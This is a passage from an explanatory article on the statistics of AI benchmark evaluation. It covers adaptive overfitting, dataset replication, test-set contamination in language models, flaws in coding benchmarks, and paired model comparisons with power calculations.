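A − A′ = (A − μ) + (μ − μ′) + (μ′ − A′).

The middle term is the distribution shift. The last term is pure chance, provided that nobody used the new items to train or choose the model. The first term contains chance too, plus whatever selection and contamination added to the old score. Recht and colleagues treat those two together, since training on the test set is an extreme form of adapting to it. Separating them gives four parts:

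old score − new score = item sampling + selection + contamination + distribution shift.

A population interval accounts only for the error from sampling test items. That error averages zero over repeated samples, but selection and contamination tend to raise the score on the old test set, and a shift in distribution between the two sets can raise or lower the score on the new one.

### Picking the best of many models

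Suppose 100 models all have a generalised accuracy of 75%, meaning that they would average 75% on new items, and a laboratory tests them on the same 10,000 items. Each score has a standard error of 0.43 points. If the models' errors are unrelated, the highest score will be about 76.1%, and its 95% interval, roughly 75.3% to 76.9%, will exclude 75%. The formula works for a model picked at random, but here the laboratory picked the model whose score was raised most by chance.

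A wider margin can allow for this. For one model and n independent right-or-wrong items, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the score misses generalised accuracy by more than t:

P(|A − μ| > t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

With k models, the chance that at least one score misses by more than t can't exceed the sum of the k separate chances, which is at most 2ke^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives

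t = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k scores, including the highest, are within t of the models' true accuracies. For 10,000 items and δ = 0.05, t is 1.4 points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. The usual margin for one model is at most 1.0 point. Hoeffding's is wider because it holds for every accuracy and sample size. The margin grows slowly with k because k is inside a logarithm. It is much larger for small test sets, reaching 10.3 points for a thousand models and 500 items.

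### Choosing after seeing the scores

That derivation needs a list of k models that doesn't depend on the test items. Developers usually test a model, look at the score, change something and test again. Their thousandth model then depends on the test items through the 999 earlier scores, so it wasn't on any list fixed in advance.

An artificial example shows how badly the bound can fail. A test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and somebody submits 1,000 files of random guesses. The scores scatter around 50%. The submitter reverses every answer in the files that scored below 50%, so the files now match the hidden answers about 50.4% of the time on average. The submitter then combines the files by taking the majority answer to each question. This adds up their slight advantages, and the combined file scores about 60%. The same procedure would still score about 50% on new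 questions, so the test score is about 10 points too high, although the bound for about a thousand fixed models allows an error of only 2.3 points.

The bound fails because k doesn't include every file that could have been the final one. The final file depends on 1,000 results, each "above or below 50%", so it could have been any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ files. If k includes all of them, the bound is valid and t is 18.7 points. In general, the error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, instead of the square root of its logarithm.

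*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that limits on description length, a form of this counting, can give valid guarantees when analysts adapt to earlier results. Its main proposal is a reusable holdout, an algorithm that answers the analyst's queries without giving direct access to the test data. For each query, it compares the results on the training and test data. If they are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the test items. Otherwise it returns the test result with random noise added. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of "bad" hypotheses this method can protect against grows only with the square of the test set's size.

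Competition organisers have an easier task, because they only need an accurate score for each team's best submission. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed an algorithm that publishes a new score only if a submission clearly beats the team's previous best, and otherwise repeats the old score. Nearly all the random files above would get the same reply, so the participant would not know which ones to combine. Using many accounts partly defeats this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that M accounts require about M/ε³ test items to keep the error below ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 10,000 items would limit the error to about 5 percentage points with one account and 10 points with ten.

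These guarantees cover the worst case, but developers don't normally set out to attack a benchmark. Kaggle's machine-learning competitions offer evidence about ordinary behaviour. Participants see their scores on one part of the test data throughout a competition, and the organisers use the other part only once, for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared results on the two parts across 120 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. If the organisers split the data at random, both parts come from the same population, so a population shift can't be mistaken for an effect of selection. The result makes large selection effects less plausible elsewhere, though researchers reuse popular benchmarks for years and competitions usually end within months.

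### New pictures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues rebuilt two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. One of them, CIFAR-10, has small pictures in ten classes. For its new test set, they took 2,000 pictures from the same collection as the original, and two graduate students followed the original labelling instructions.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and larger pictures. Recht and colleagues collected candidate pictures uploaded to the photo site Flickr at about the same time as the originals. At least ten paid workers looked at each candidate and marked whether it showed the class. The share who said yes is called the picture's selection frequency. Recht and colleagues then picked ten pictures per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original test pictures.

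Every model scored lower on the new pictures. The table gives six of them, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Test and model | Original score | New score | Old rank → new rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4 (98.1–98.6) | 95.5 (94.5–96.4) | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.9 (95.5–96.3) | 89.7 (88.3–91.0) | 16 → 14 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6 (84.9–86.3) | 73.1 (71.1–75.1) | 31 → 31 |
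| ImageNet, best model | 82.9 (82.5–83.2) | 72.2 (71.3–73.1) | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3 (77.9–78.7) | 67.0 (66.1–67.9) | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 (56.1–57.0) | 44.0 (43.0–45.0) | 64 → 64 |

Chance can't explain falls this large. The best ImageNet model's score fell by 10.7 points, while the margin of error for the difference, counting sampling error in both test sets, is about 0.9 points.

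Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures were probably slightly harder. Researchers had tuned their models on the original pictures for years, but if this selection had caused the drop in scores, later models should have lost the most, because they have had more of this tuning. Instead, better models tended to lose less. A model one point ahead on the original pictures was on average 1.7 points ahead on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 points ahead on the new ImageNet set.

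They also offer a simple model of how that could work. Each picture has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct label is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean m and variance σ², a classifier's accuracy is

Φ( (skill − m) / √(σ² + 1) ).

A harder test set with the same spread of difficulties lowers the quantity inside Φ by the same amount for every classifier. In the table's CIFAR-10 results, random features, the weakest method, falls by 0.45 on this scale. The same fall would lower the best model's score from 98.4% to 95.5%, which is exactly what it scored on the new test set. A uniform rise in difficulty fits both results without any effect from extra tuning.

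The ImageNet results fit a little less well. Judging by AlexNet's fall, the best model should have scored 73.7% on the new test, but it scored 72.2%. Selection could have inflated the best model's original score by a point or two more than AlexNet's, though sampling error in the new scores could account for much of the difference. The slope of 1.1 doesn't rule out this extra inflation, because a harder test alone produces a slope above 1 among models that score well above 50%.

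Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the order and the slope would look much as they do even if tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which leaves another gap in the argument.

Small choices in data collection can change accuracy substantially. Recht and colleagues made three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures, all containing correctly labelled pictures of the same classes. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set with matched frequencies, 3.2 points lower on the set of pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points higher on the set of pictures selected most often.

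### How an attempt to match the difficulty made the test harder

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the fall in ImageNet scores to the matching of selection frequencies. They explain the problem with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Somebody flips each coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads every time. These have the same record as the coins in the first pile, but about half of them will land tails on the next flip.

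The Flickr candidates were like the second pile because they still included many unclear pictures, while ImageNet's creators had already removed most of theirs. If eight out of ten workers select a candidate, it is therefore more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same result to be an unclear picture that was selected that often by chance. In one simple model by Engstrom and colleagues, with ten workers per picture, 29% of the new test set has the selection frequencies of the unfiltered pool and the other 71% has those of ImageNet.

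A later study checked whether the new pictures were as clear as the originals by showing each picture to 40 new workers. Recht and colleagues had measured average selection frequencies (the share of workers who say a picture matches its label) of 71% for the original pictures and 73% for the new ones. The later study measured 85.2% and 80.7%, so the new pictures were less clear than the originals.

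Engstrom and colleagues then reweighted the new pictures to match the original selection frequencies. This cut the average fall in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7, and two methods of correcting for the remaining noise cut it to 4.6 and 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The artefact is itself a distribution shift. The models really were less accurate on the new pictures, but mostly because those pictures were less clear.

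Nobody knows how to divide the remaining 3.6 points between selection and other kinds of shift, because that would require knowing μ, the generalised accuracy over the original population, and nobody can draw more pictures from that population. Engstrom and colleagues also treat sampling error as negligible. This is reasonable next to 11.7 points but less so next to 3.6, since the simple formula gives a margin of about 0.9 points for 10,000 pictures.

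### Test items in the training data

Language models train on huge amounts of text from the web, where people also publish and discuss benchmark questions, whereas an image classifier usually trains on a known set of labelled pictures. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched one large training collection and classed 27.7% of the items in MMLU and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a science test, as contaminated. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) put the share at 13.8% in a sample of 513 MMLU questions. These figures depend on which text researchers search and how close a match they require. Figures for single subjects are also very uncertain because they can rest on few questions. For example, the second paper's 66.7% for philosophy comes from about nine questions, which gives a Wilson interval of 35% to 88%.

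Even when a test question is found in the training data, its effect on the score has to be estimated separately. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* estimates gains of 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the subject category. It also tested six models on 100 questions with altered wording. Accuracy fell by 7.0 points on average when the new wording referred to things indirectly. Some of that fall may have occurred because indirect questions can be harder to understand, rather than because the models had memorised the originals.

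A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of contamination by training similar models with and without the test items. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) did this with MATH, a set of competition problems. With just one copy of the test set in its training data, a model performed better than the paper's scaling law predicts for unlimited training on clean data. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect. The largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than leading models have, so the size of the effect may be different for them.

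Some models recite test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models (models before the training that turns them into assistants) a question from a benchmark and let them keep writing after the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, that were not in its input. Over many runs, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One recited program included a typing error from the original.

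The paper's "Anti-Hack" score counts every recited item as wrong. Across 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's average falls from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moves it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base loses only 1.5 points.

The Anti-Hack score gives no credit for recited items, which a model might have solved anyway, so it isn't a good estimate of generalised accuracy. ERNIE scored 91.2% on GSM8K, and its Anti-Hack score is 17.2%. That 17.2% comes entirely from the 19.9% of problems it didn't recite, so it solved about 86% of those, compared with 92% of the recited ones. On HumanEval it solved all six problems that it didn't recite. The accuracies on unrecited problems may also be inflated, since a model can learn from a problem without later reciting it word for word. The recitation is therefore strong evidence that the test items were in the training data, but it reveals little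 about how many points they added.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that leaderboards publish leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score is useful, but it has the same problem, because the clean items may be easier or harder than the rest.

Writing new items avoids both problems. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems meant to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some families of models did clearly worse on GSM1k, while the strongest models of the time did about as well as on GSM8K. Harder problems should have lowered every model's accuracy, so the uneven drop suggests that some developers had trained their models on GSM8K problems or close imitations.

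### Coding benchmarks in 2026

SWE-bench Verified has the same exposure problem, because its 500 software repair tasks and their solutions come from public code. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. The simple formula gives the higher score a margin of ±3.4 points. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two problems that this margin does not account for.

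The first is contamination. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for information about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter, recalled from a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, nearly twice the margin.

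The second problem is faulty tests. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. Many tests rejected correct solutions, for example because they required a function name that the description never gave. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since models are more likely to fail faulty tasks.

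The research group Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page of the same name, which covers its own runs of the benchmark. Those runs use 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on Epoch AI's systems. The page also gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors, which OpenAI's audit suggests was too low. In Epoch AI's separate review of the benchmark, Brand and Denain rate the contamination risk as high.

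Tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) kept the 500 tasks but strengthened the tests for 251 of them, and the top five agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 points. Since the tasks are the same, chance in which tasks were sampled can't explain the fall. The scores fell because the new tests changed what counts as a solution.

In February OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A system that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so at least about 10 points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. A system can pass a broken task if the tests are too lenient or if it somehow meets requirements that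 the description leaves out.

DeepSWE is a newer benchmark of 113 coding tasks. According to Epoch AI, its developers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects, which limits contamination. Each system attempts the full set four times, and the published interval covers only the variation between those runs, with the dataset held fixed.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares two models on 89 DeepSWE tasks and on the MaxxBench versions of those tasks, which have slightly different requirements or starting code. The paper reports no intervals, so the margins in this table come from the simple formula with 89 tasks.

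| Model | DeepSWE | MaxxBench | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8 ± 8.9 | 62.5 | 13.3 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8 ± 7.7 | 68.0 | 15.8 |

Both new scores are outside the original interval. The interval slightly overstates how much the scores could differ by chance, because the two benchmarks contain versions of the same tasks and an easy selection would raise both scores. Answer noise is more relevant. The models attempted each original task four times and each modified task twice, which gives the falls a margin of error of at most about 8 points. The falls are therefore real for these 89 tasks, but their cause isn't clear. The models may have learned the original tasks too specifically, or the changes may have made the tasks harder.

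The paper has more direct evidence of exposure from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. While solving 63 of its tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro mentioned apparent rules from the hidden tests on nine of them, and its predecessor did so on one. An automatic judge identified these cases, and some could be good guesses. In a separate probe, the newer model listed the vocal ranges that the tests for a choral harmony task check, but it could have guessed them because singers' ranges are fairly conventional.

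Some new versions of a benchmark are meant to differ from the old one. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks, whose reference solutions change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. All six models in its comparison scored lower, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9% and from third place to last. A uniform rise in difficulty fitted the CIFAR-10 results well, but it can't explain such different falls from similar starting scores. SWE-2 might cope badly with large tasks, or its developers might have tuned it to the older version, and the two scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

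### Which causes can each study separate?

| Comparison | What it isolates or rules out | What it can't separate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kaggle rankings (Roelofs et al.) | Isolates selection, if the split is random | Little, within a competition |
| New CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (Recht and colleagues) | Rules out chance and strongly growing selection | Constant selection and shift |
| Remeasured ImageNet (Engstrom and colleagues) | Attributes about 8 of 11.7 points to less clear pictures | Selection and other shifts in the rest |
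| GSM1k | Makes a uniform rise in difficulty unlikely | Leaked problems and close imitations |
| Test copies in training data (*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*) | Isolates contamination in small models | The size of the effect in large models |
| Recited items (*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*) | Shows exposure to the test | Memory and ability in the score |
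| Stronger tests (*SWE-ABS*) | Isolates the scoring rule | Exposure and ability in the remaining score |
| DeepSWE and MaxxBench | Rules out answer noise | Overfitting, contamination and harder tasks |

Recht and colleagues describe a design that would remove distribution shift from the comparison, although they knew of no such data for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. A benchmark's creators would collect more items than they need, split them at random, publish one half and keep the other hidden for several years. With 5,000 items in each half and accuracy around 75%, the difference in a model's accuracy between the halves would have a margin of error of about 1.7 points. A larger gap in favour of the published half would point to selection or contamination. Testing models whose training data predate the benchmark would help separate the two, because they can't have trained on its items.

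## Does a higher score on shared questions show a better model?

Suppose two deterministic models take the same test of 100 true-or-false questions. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. B is certainly better on this dataset, since a rerun would give 50 and 52 again. Kotawala (2026) notes in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that the gap on exactly these questions is a fixed quantity, so it needs no hypothesis test.

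Wang uses this example, in which B leads A by 2 points on 100 questions, to show that B isn't reliably better at questions of this kind. If the models' errors are unrelated, B alone is right on about 26 questions, A alone is right on about 24, and both are right or both are wrong on the other 50. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. The 95% population interval for B's lead runs from −12 to +16 points, so another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

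The models' errors may be related, though. If B gets all of A's 50 questions right and two more, the standard error is only 1.4 points. The lead is still inconclusive, because the models differ on only two questions. If they were equally good in general, each question on which they differ would be like a coin flip, and one model would win both questions half the time. Even if B lost none, it would have to win at least six for the probability of such a one-sided result to fall below 5% (2 × 1/2⁶ ≈ 3%).

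### What pairing removes and what it keeps

Let A and B now stand for the two models' scores on one item drawn at random. The deviation of A − B from its average is A's deviation minus B's deviation. Squaring this gives the two squared deviations minus twice their product, and averaging over items gives

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average product of the two deviations. It is positive when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. A positive covariance makes the difference between their scores more precise than it would be if the scores were unrelated. This gain in precision is lost when the models answer different questions. In Wang's illustration, one model scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, which may have been easier.

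As before, each score is a success probability plus answer noise, so A = x_A + ε_A and B = x_B + ε_B. The models answer separately, so their answer noise on an item is unrelated and Cov(A, B) = Cov(x_A, x_B). If each model answers each of n items K times, the variance of the difference between their average scores is

population variance = ( Var(x_A − x_B) + (E[σ_A²] + E[σ_B²])/K ) / n,

fixed-dataset variance = (E[σ_A²] + E[σ_B²]) / (nK).

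Pairing affects only Var(x_A − x_B). Suppose each success probability is the sum of the model's average, an amount for how easy the item is for both models, and an amount for how well the item suits that model. Subtraction cancels the shared difficulty. If B is exactly 3 percentage points more likely than A to solve each item, this variance is zero, and the choice of items doesn't affect the measured lead. If A is better at algebra and B at geometry, their difference still depends on how many algebra questions the test contains. A change in the mix of signs probably caused the few-shot reversal on Traffic Signs in the same way.

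Answer noise remains in full, because a lucky guess by one model doesn't help the other. Pairing therefore leaves the fixed-dataset interval unchanged.

In the made-up 200-item test with ten answers per item, the fixed-dataset margin for the difference is 2.6 points. The population margin is 4.7 points if an item's difficulty for one model is unrelated to its difficulty for the other. It falls to 2.8 if 95% of items are hard for both models or for neither, and to 2.6 if all of them are.

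To calculate the paired population interval, an evaluator subtracts the two scores on each item, takes the variance of those differences, divides by n and takes the square root. With one right-or-wrong answer per item, every difference is +1, 0 or −1, and for a small lead the standard error is about

√(d/n),

where d is the share of items on which the models get different results. For the two deterministic models with unrelated errors, d is 0.5, which gives the 7 points again.

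A larger lead can be weaker evidence that a model is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) tests changes to systems that answer questions about videos. It treats a gain of 3.0 points from one kind of change as more informative than a gain of 3.5 points from another, because the first altered the results on far fewer questions.

When items share sources, Miller uses the clustered formula with score differences in place of scores.

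### Overlapping intervals don't settle a comparison

Readers often check whether two models' error bars overlap, but the bars can overlap even when the paired interval for the difference in scores excludes zero. Miller gives an example with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, that score 65.5% and 63.0% on 5,000 mathematics problems. Their separate 95% intervals, roughly 64.2% to 66.8% and 61.7% to 64.3%, overlap slightly, while the paired interval for Galleon's lead runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points.

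Dreadnought leads on two other benchmarks, by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM. Both leads are larger than Galleon's, but neither is statistically significant, because HumanEval has only 164 problems and MGSM has the same 250 questions in ten languages. Someone who counted benchmark wins would prefer Dreadnought, even though Galleon has the only significant lead.

If r is the correlation between the models' scores on the same items, the standard error of the difference is

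√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B ).

With a margin of 4 points on each score, the difference has a margin of 5.7 points if r, the correlation between the two models' scores on the same questions, is 0, 4.0 if r is 0.5, and 1.8 if r is 0.9. The two error bars are the same in all three cases. If the separate intervals don't overlap, the difference between two models chosen in advance is significant, because the standard error of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two standard errors. If the intervals overlap, the reader needs the paired result to tell whether the difference is significant.

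### Wang's measurements

How much pairing helps depends on how alike real models are. Wang, who first released the study in December 2025 and revised it in 2026, measured this by comparing all pairs of models on many benchmarks, using millions of question-level results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. For each pair, Wang estimated three quantities:

- Paired answer noise is the variance between repeated answers to the same question, averaged over questions and added up for the two models.
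- Paired item-sampling noise is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the models' average scores, minus the answer noise that remains in those averages.
- Total noise is the sum of the two. Where a leaderboard has only one answer per question, this is the only one of the three that Wang could estimate.

The subtraction in the second step matters because two identical models have no paired item-sampling noise, but their averages over five answers still differ by chance on most questions. Wang tested the estimators on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, using 1,000 answers per problem from each model. With five answers per problem and no subtraction, the typical error was about 70%, even in simulated datasets of 2,000 problems.

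Wang found that the total noise is fairly predictable. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference between two similar models is usually about the same as the standard error of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/n). For unrelated models it would be √2 times as large. A reader can therefore judge a published comparison without the question-level data. On SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks and scores around 80%, a lead has to exceed about 3.5 points to be significant if each model is run once.

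A simple statistical model explains the pattern. Suppose both models have the same success probability on each question, and that these probabilities follow a U-shaped distribution, Beta(p, 1 − p), with many of them near 0 or 1. Half the variance of a single answer then comes from differences between questions and half from answer noise. Pairing removes the variance between questions but keeps the answer noise from both models, so the difference between their scores has the same variance as one model's score.

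The next table gives Wang's figures for models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems. "Averaged" means the models answer each problem many times.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Lead needed for significance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpaired, one answer | about 6 points | about 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
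| Paired, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone helps only moderately, because each reduces only one source of noise. Together they reduce the smallest detectable lead from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Wang notes that the Llama 3 technical report gives unpaired margins of error of about 7 points on HumanEval, so many of its comparisons fall short of the roughly 10-point lead needed without pairing.

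The last row is so much better because paired answer noise usually exceeds paired item-sampling noise. On MATH500, the standard error from item sampling was typically less than half the standard error from answer noise. Wang suggests that language models resemble one another because developers train them on similar data with similar methods, so models with similar scores tend to find the same questions hard.

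### When the two intervals nearly coincide

Successive versions of one model resemble each other even more. A training curve plots a model's benchmark score at points during training, usually on the same questions each time. Wang points out that the only noise such a curve shows is answer noise, so in theory two well-separated curves don't show which model would do better on new questions. On training curves for SWE-bench Verified, however, the standard error from item sampling was only about a sixth of that from answer noise, so this problem mattered little in practice.

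Figures on the study's website suggest an even smaller ratio, about a ninth. There Wang gives a paired standard error of 1.9 points in total and 0.22 points from item sampling. For a single score, the standard error is 2.2 points in total and 1.8 points from item sampling. The 95% margins below, in percentage points, are calculated from those four numbers.

| Answers per task | Difference, fixed-dataset | Difference, population | Single score, population |
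| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.4 | 3.5 |

With one answer per task, the fixed-dataset and population intervals for the difference are practically the same. An evaluator who compares two such models by rerunning the same 500 tasks therefore gets nearly the correct interval for new tasks of the same kind. Ignoring item-sampling noise is almost harmless here, though it is a serious mistake for a single score. The intervals differ again once averaging has removed most of the answer noise. At 100 answers per task, the population margin is about 1.5 times the fixed-dataset margin. With more answers, the fixed-dataset margin approaches zero, while the population margin levels off at 0.4.

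The table also resolves an apparent conflict with the LeetCode study, in which Zhou and colleagues found that repeated runs narrow a single model's interval by at most 23%. Most of the variance in a single score comes from the choice of problems, which repeated runs don't affect. Pairing can remove most of that variance from a comparison, leaving mainly answer noise, which repeated runs do reduce.

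Item sampling adds more noise to a paired comparison when the models are less similar. On MATH500, Wang typically found that the standard deviation of this noise was at most about half that of the noise from sampling one answer per item. If it is half, the population interval is 12% wider than the fixed-dataset interval with one answer per item and 87% wider with ten.

Temperature also changes the balance between answer noise and item-sampling noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, Wang found that answer noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and item-sampling noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Zhou and colleagues ran most of their models at 0.3. They ranked 16 models and compared neighbours on the same resampled problems. Even with five answers to each of the 99 problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs were too close to separate.

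In one of Wang's training comparisons, one model led another by 1.7 standard errors with one answer per question, and by 3.5 when Wang averaged the results over five consecutive saved versions of each model. This is close to the 3.6 expected from a ratio of one sixth if the lead itself stayed the same. However, the averaged result compares two stretches of training, because the five saved versions are slightly different models. Neither result covers retraining the models with other random seeds.

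Averaging many answers per question can also make very small differences significant. Suppose A has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 true-or-false questions and B has a 61% chance. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, too large to detect a 1-point gap. With enough answers per question, the gap becomes significant. But if each model answers many times and submits its most common answer, both score 100%. Wang gives another case, in which A has a 10% chance on every question, while B always solves half of them and never solves the rest. B has the higher average, 50% against 10%, but if the user can check answers and keep trying, A eventually solves every question and B stays at 50%. A precise difference in average score therefore doesn't show which model is better for a user who can check answers or take the most common one.

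All of Wang's data come from tests that score answers as right or wrong, so the findings may not carry over to graded essays or preference ratings. There are also exceptions on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, where models that score close to random guessing behave more like unrelated models.

The study also makes no correction for related items, although SWE-bench takes many tasks from the same repositories. Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, suggests that this could matter. The models ranked fourth and fifth differed by 6.6 points over 12,032 questions. The margin of error on this lead is about 0.9 points if the questions are treated as independent, but about 4.9 points if they are grouped into the benchmark's 14 subjects, because the lead was concentrated in certain subjects. As with the rank intervals on MMLU, the wider margin is the one that applies to new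 subjects.

### How many items does a comparison need?

An evaluator can calculate in advance whether a test is large enough. A difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the measured one would fall short half the time. To detect it 80% of the time (a "power" of 80%), the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting the difference δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives Miller's formula,

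n = 2.80² × ( Var(x_A − x_B) + E[σ_A²]/K_A + E[σ_B²]/K_B ) / δ²,

where K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per item from each model.

In Miller's example, there is no answer noise, Var(x_A − x_B) is 1/9 and the evaluator wants to detect a difference of 3 points. The formula gives 969 items, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. However, the variance should be 1/12. Miller spreads each model's success probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, so they have a variance of 1/12, and assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. The variance of the difference is then 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12, and 727 items would be enough. The figure of 969 would be correct if the correlation were one third.

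Answer noise changes the result much more than this correction does. With the same evenly spread success probabilities, each model has an answer-noise variance of 1/6. Keeping Miller's 1/9, the evaluator needs about 3,900 items with one answer each, or about 1,260 with ten. Under these assumptions, a benchmark of 1,000 items is too small to detect a 3-point difference unless the models answer each item repeatedly. The number of items needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting 1 point takes nine times as many items as detecting 3. For a 198-item test, Miller calculates that ten answers per item instead of one would reduce the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5.

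Some power calculations leave out Var(x_A − x_B), so they apply only to the questions already in the benchmark. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports such a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues, in which detecting a 2-point gain in a coding agent takes about 9 runs of SWE-bench Verified and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Those numbers match a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs.

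Adding Wang's item-sampling error of 0.22 points for closely related models raises the required numbers of runs to about 10 and 57. If the item-sampling error were above 0.36 points, as it may well be for models from different developers, no number of runs on these 500 tasks would give 80% power to detect a 1-point gain.

With one right-or-wrong answer per item, the smallest difference a test can reliably detect is about 2.80 × √(d/n), where d is the share of items on which two systems disagree and n is the number of items. *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with 322 test items, uses a stricter 1% significance level, which replaces 2.80 with 3.42. Its five best systems disagree on 3.6% of items on average, so the smallest detectable difference is about 3.6 points, but the largest gap among the five is 2.8 points. Each language has only about 26 items, so two systems that disagree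 on a quarter of them would need a gap of 34 points for the test to reliably separate them. Their scores can differ by at most 25 points, so the benchmark doesn't rank systems by language.

Software can easily give the wrong sample size. According to Kotawala, several common calculators return the number of items for unpaired tests, and a user may try to adjust it by multiplying by 1 − r. For scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 items instead of the correct 1,028, because the shortcut counts the variance of only one model, while the difference contains the variance of both. Kotawala also mistakenly describes Miller's formula as unpaired, although it includes the covariance between the models.

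Kotawala applied the paired calculation to real leaderboards and called a lead unresolved if it was smaller than 2.80 standard errors. This is a stricter test than significance at the 5% level. After grouping by subject, the 6.6-point lead on MMLU-Pro is significant but unresolved. Among the top ten MMLU-Pro models, 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs were unresolved without grouping and 6 with it, despite the 12,032 questions. On the four tests examined from the first Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, 11 of 40 comparisons were unresolved. These included all seven with a gap of 2 points or less and none with a gap above 5.

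### Comparing many models at once

Readers can compare many pairs of models on a leaderboard, and each comparison adds another chance of a false positive. Four equally good models form six pairs. If the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. The tests aren't independent, because each model appears in three pairs. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated this case with 400 shared questions and found a rate of 19%.

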